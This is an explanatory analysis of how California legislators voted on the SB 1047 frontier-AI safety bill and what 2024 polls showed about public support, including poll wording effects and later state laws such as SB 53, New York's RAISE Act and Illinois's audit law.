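SB 1047 drew more opposition from Democrats than any of the other 161 bills. Seven Democrats voted against it, and no other bill drew more than three Democratic no votes. It accounted for almost a third of the 23 no votes that Democrats cast on all 162 bills.

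The Assembly also voted on several other AI bills that day, and they did much better.

| Bill | Subject | Assembly vote |
|---|---|---|
| SB 892 | Standards for state agencies buying AI systems | 75–0 |
| AB 2355 | Disclosure of AI use in political ads | 75–0 |
| SB 942 | Tools and labels for identifying AI-generated content | 73–0 |
| AB 2602 | Contracts for digital replicas of performers | 73–0 |
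| AB 2655 | Deceptive election content on large online platforms | 59–8 |
| SB 1047 | Catastrophic harm from the largest AI models | 48–16 |

Even on AB 2655, all eight no votes came from Republicans. Assembly members were therefore comfortable with regulating AI in general but disagreed about the kind of regulation in SB 1047. That fits the critics' view that existing harms, such as deepfakes, were the more widely accepted reason to pass AI laws. But 48 members also voted for SB 1047, which addressed harms that had not yet happened, and most of them were Democrats who could see other Democrats voting against it.

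### Why legislators so rarely vote no

The voting on August 28 was typical. CalMatters used its Digital Democracy database to analyze more than a million votes that sitting legislators had cast in committees and on the floor since 2017, and found that Democrats voted "no" less than 1 percent of the time. Among the Assembly Democrats who voted for SB 1047, Mike Fong and Pilar Schiavo had never voted "no," and Speaker Robert Rivas had done so nine times in 12,308 votes.

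The table compares the averages with the Assembly's vote on SB 1047. The averages cover both chambers and include committee votes, so the comparison is only approximate.

| | Average since 2017 | SB 1047 in the Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats voting no | Under 1% | 11% |
| Democrats with no vote recorded | 4.5% | 15% |
| Republicans voting no | 21% | 53% |
| Republicans with no vote recorded | About 12% | 35% |

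SB 1047 was controversial by the legislature's standards. Democrats voted "no" less than 0.5 percent of the time in 2024, according to a later analysis by CalMatters. SB 1047 received seven Democratic "no" votes in the Assembly, where 62 Democrats voting at that rate would cast about one for every three bills.

Democrats had a large majority, so most of the bills they voted on came from colleagues in their own party, and members could be punished for voting no. Assembly leaders briefly took a committee assignment away from Jasmeet Bains in 2023 after she cast the only Democratic vote against a gas-price bill that Newsom wanted. Bains was also one of the seven Democrats who voted against SB 1047. Anthony Rendon, a former Speaker, told a labor group that the green button, which means aye, nearly always meant "you're doing the right thing".

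Legislators who dislike a bill often just don't vote. Bill Essayli, a Republican, told CalMatters that "not voting is a polite 'no'". Mike Gatto, a former Democratic Assembly member, listed other motives, including sparing a colleague's feelings, keeping an awkward vote off one's record and holding out for a favor. In 2023, Wiener himself was one of four Democrats on a Senate committee who killed a bill about warnings to fentanyl dealers by not voting on it.

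A tally with no noes can therefore hide a good deal of doubt. On August 28 the Assembly passed SB 1432, a bill on hospital buildings, by 56–0, although 77 members had answered the roll that morning. Seven senators likewise cast no vote when the Senate passed SB 1047 by 32–1 in May, but nobody knows how many were absent and how many withheld their votes to avoid openly opposing the bill.

Democratic legislators still rarely voted no after the 2024 session. In a later count reported by LAist, the average Democrat cast fewer than nine "no" votes in about 2,200 opportunities. Assembly member Ávila Farías cast the most of any Democrat, with 41.

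KQED reported that the rarity of no votes suggests most bills' fates are settled before anyone votes. Authors have little reason to call a vote they expect to lose, and nearly every bill that gets as far as a public hearing or floor vote passes. CalMatters counted 189 vetoes by Newsom, more than seven times the number of bills that the Legislature voted down. A Democrat with doubts about a bill could vote aye to avoid annoying its author and leave the governor to stop it. There is no direct evidence that anyone did this with SB 1047, but this system makes it easy to vote aye despite doubts.

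California's legislature is also very partisan. Latner, Dekhtyar and colleagues cite roll-call research that ranked it among the most polarized in the country. Studies of polarization depend on votes where members disagree, so a legislature can rank as polarized even if many of its votes are unanimous. This combination makes "bipartisan" a weak description of a California bill. On August 28, most bills had the votes of nearly every Republican present, while SB 1047 had two Republican votes.

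This weakens the argument from the margins, but more for some votes than others. The Senate's 32–1 vote in May looks the most impressive but is the weakest evidence, since an uncontroversial bill would normally get the same result. The Assembly's 48–16 vote is stronger evidence, because enough Democrats voted no or didn't vote that a member could do either without standing out, and most still voted aye. Some no doubt did so out of habit or to help Wiener, but habit is a less likely explanation when so many of their colleagues broke with it.

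### What the polls found

Polls in 2024 found between 28 and 80 percent support for SB 1047. None is known to have come from a university or news organization, and most came from groups that wanted the bill to pass.

David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found some of the highest support, with 77 percent in favor. The question described companies testing powerful AI systems before release and adding "reasonable safeguards" if the tests showed that a system could, for example, shut down the power grid. It mentioned no costs or objections. The polling firm's summary does not name a client.

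At the other extreme, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), a poll by the firm Bold Decision, reported 28 percent support and 46 percent opposition. It also did not name a client. The question included only reasons to oppose the bill, namely that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. Just before this question, the pollster told respondents that AI could bring 11 million new jobs to the state within five years. The claim about startups was misleading, since the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train.

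The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for rules against catastrophic AI risk, had a clear preference, but it tried to give both sides' arguments and its questions were more balanced. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) told people that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering" and expected the bill to hurt small developers. The survey found 59 percent for the bill and 20 percent against.

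In September the AI Policy Institute wrote a new set of questions with Dean Ball, one of the bill's most persistent critics. The question on SB 1047 included opponents' warning that the bill could damage open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, with majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans in favor.

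| Poll (2024) | Sample | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely California voters | For only | 77% | Not given |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,000 Californians | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely California voters | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

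The September poll is the best of these because a critic had a chance to remove slanted wording. Its result was also close to July's. A reasonable estimate is that about 60 percent of California voters favored the bill after hearing a short case for and against it. The institute ran both polls using online panels, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if another organization had found the same thing.

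Each campaign promoted the polling that favored it. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) called the July result "broad and overwhelming support", which overstates a figure of 59 percent. In September, Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80 percent of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign the bill. The group, which called itself a co-sponsor of the bill, had commissioned the poll, and most respondents presumably lived outside California. Lovely (2024), in *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill*, accused the industry of using a push poll, which is designed to change opinions instead of measuring them.

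The answer choices affected the poll results as much as the arguments did. When Rosenblatt asked whether the federal government or the states were better placed to make AI policy, 51 percent chose the federal government and 25 percent the states. The poll that Ball helped write asked what should happen if Congress didn't act, and 47 percent wanted California to take the lead, against 34 percent who wanted only federal rules. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found that 73 percent chose both when a later national survey allowed it. These answers don't really conflict, since many people seem to have wanted national rules, and state rules too if national ones didn't arrive.

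### How firm was the public's support?

Public support for the bill was broad but not very strong. In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, 59 percent of respondents supported the bill, but only 52 percent said Newsom should sign it and 47 percent said their own legislators should vote for it. As the questions became more specific, the share who were unsure rose from 22 percent to 38 percent, while opposition did not grow. Almost half said that a legislator's support for the bill would not affect their vote in the next election.

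People also supported the bill's aim more than the new state office it would have created. Requiring safety measures against dangerous capabilities had 74 percent support. The office, called the Frontier Model Division, had 53 percent, with a third unsure, and legislators later removed it from the bill. A few weeks after that poll, the AI Policy Institute polled Californians again, about changes that Anthropic had requested. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, claimed in its *Poll* that there was an "undeniable public mandate" for the stricter version, including the new office. That is hard to believe about the office, since a third of voters had no opinion on it in July.

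The September poll also tested how people reacted to the names on each side. The list of supporters included "the majority of the California State Legislature", along with Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and the service workers' union. The opponents included Nancy Pelosi and London Breed. Respondents sided with the supporters by 48 percent to 33 percent, a lead of 15 points, compared with 37 points on the bill itself. The wording of the two questions differed in other ways, so the names may not explain the whole drop. Still, the Legislature's approval, which supporters often used as an argument, does not seem to have settled the matter for voters.

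These results don't show that most Californians were AI doomers. The questions about the bill gave cyberattacks, biological weapons and power grid failures as examples of what might go wrong, but did not ask whether AI might escape human control or wipe out humanity. Someone could support SB 1047 in every poll and still think the idea of human extinction absurd. The results support Nathan Calvin's argument that ordinary worries about security were reason enough to back the bill, but they don't measure how popular the more unusual worries of some of its authors were.

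### Did later laws make the bill look more mainstream?

Before Newsom decided on the bill, IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* suggested that the Legislature's approval might foreshadow a leading role for the state on AI, whether or not the bill became law. That guess held up in late September 2025, a year after the veto, when Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), also written by Wiener. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed the act among the policy innovations that might shape the technology's future.

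SB 53 is milder than SB 1047. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report safety incidents. SB 1047 would have given them 72 hours. SB 53 also has no equivalent of SB 1047's compulsory audits, shutdown requirement or ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company must explain how it handles catastrophic risk, but it still decides whether to release a model.

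Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is also evidence about why he vetoed SB 1047. Like SB 1047, SB 53 focuses on the most powerful models and the biggest developers, an approach he had objected to in the earlier bill. He may have changed his mind about that approach, but it seems more likely that he could accept it when the duties were lighter. That suggests the strictness of SB 1047 mattered more than he implied in his veto message.

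New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers reported that it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost the developer of a $100 million model about ten times as much.

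In July 2026, Illinois's governor signed the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). SB 1047 would have required such audits from 2026. At least one of that bill's tougher provisions has therefore proved politically possible, although in another state and with a later start date.

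Three large states have now written rules for the companies building the most powerful models, which suggests that concern about catastrophic AI risk extends beyond a small movement. But these laws only partly support the claim that SB 1047's backers were right about public opinion in 2024. The new laws rely mainly on disclosure, which is easier to support than a power to keep a model off the market. Some opponents of SB 1047, including Ball, had been open to rules of this kind.

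GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) also reported that Massachusetts voters generally supported nine proposed rules, including reports of urgent safety problems within 24 hours, protection for whistleblowers and fines of up to $1 million per violation. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a group that works on AI policy, said people felt "a little disoriented" by the speed of change and wanted their representatives to act. Nearly 40 percent of those polled said they used AI tools several times a week. By 2026, AI was more capable and these voters knew it better than Californians had in 2024, so their support may reflect what has happened since the veto as much as any view they already held.
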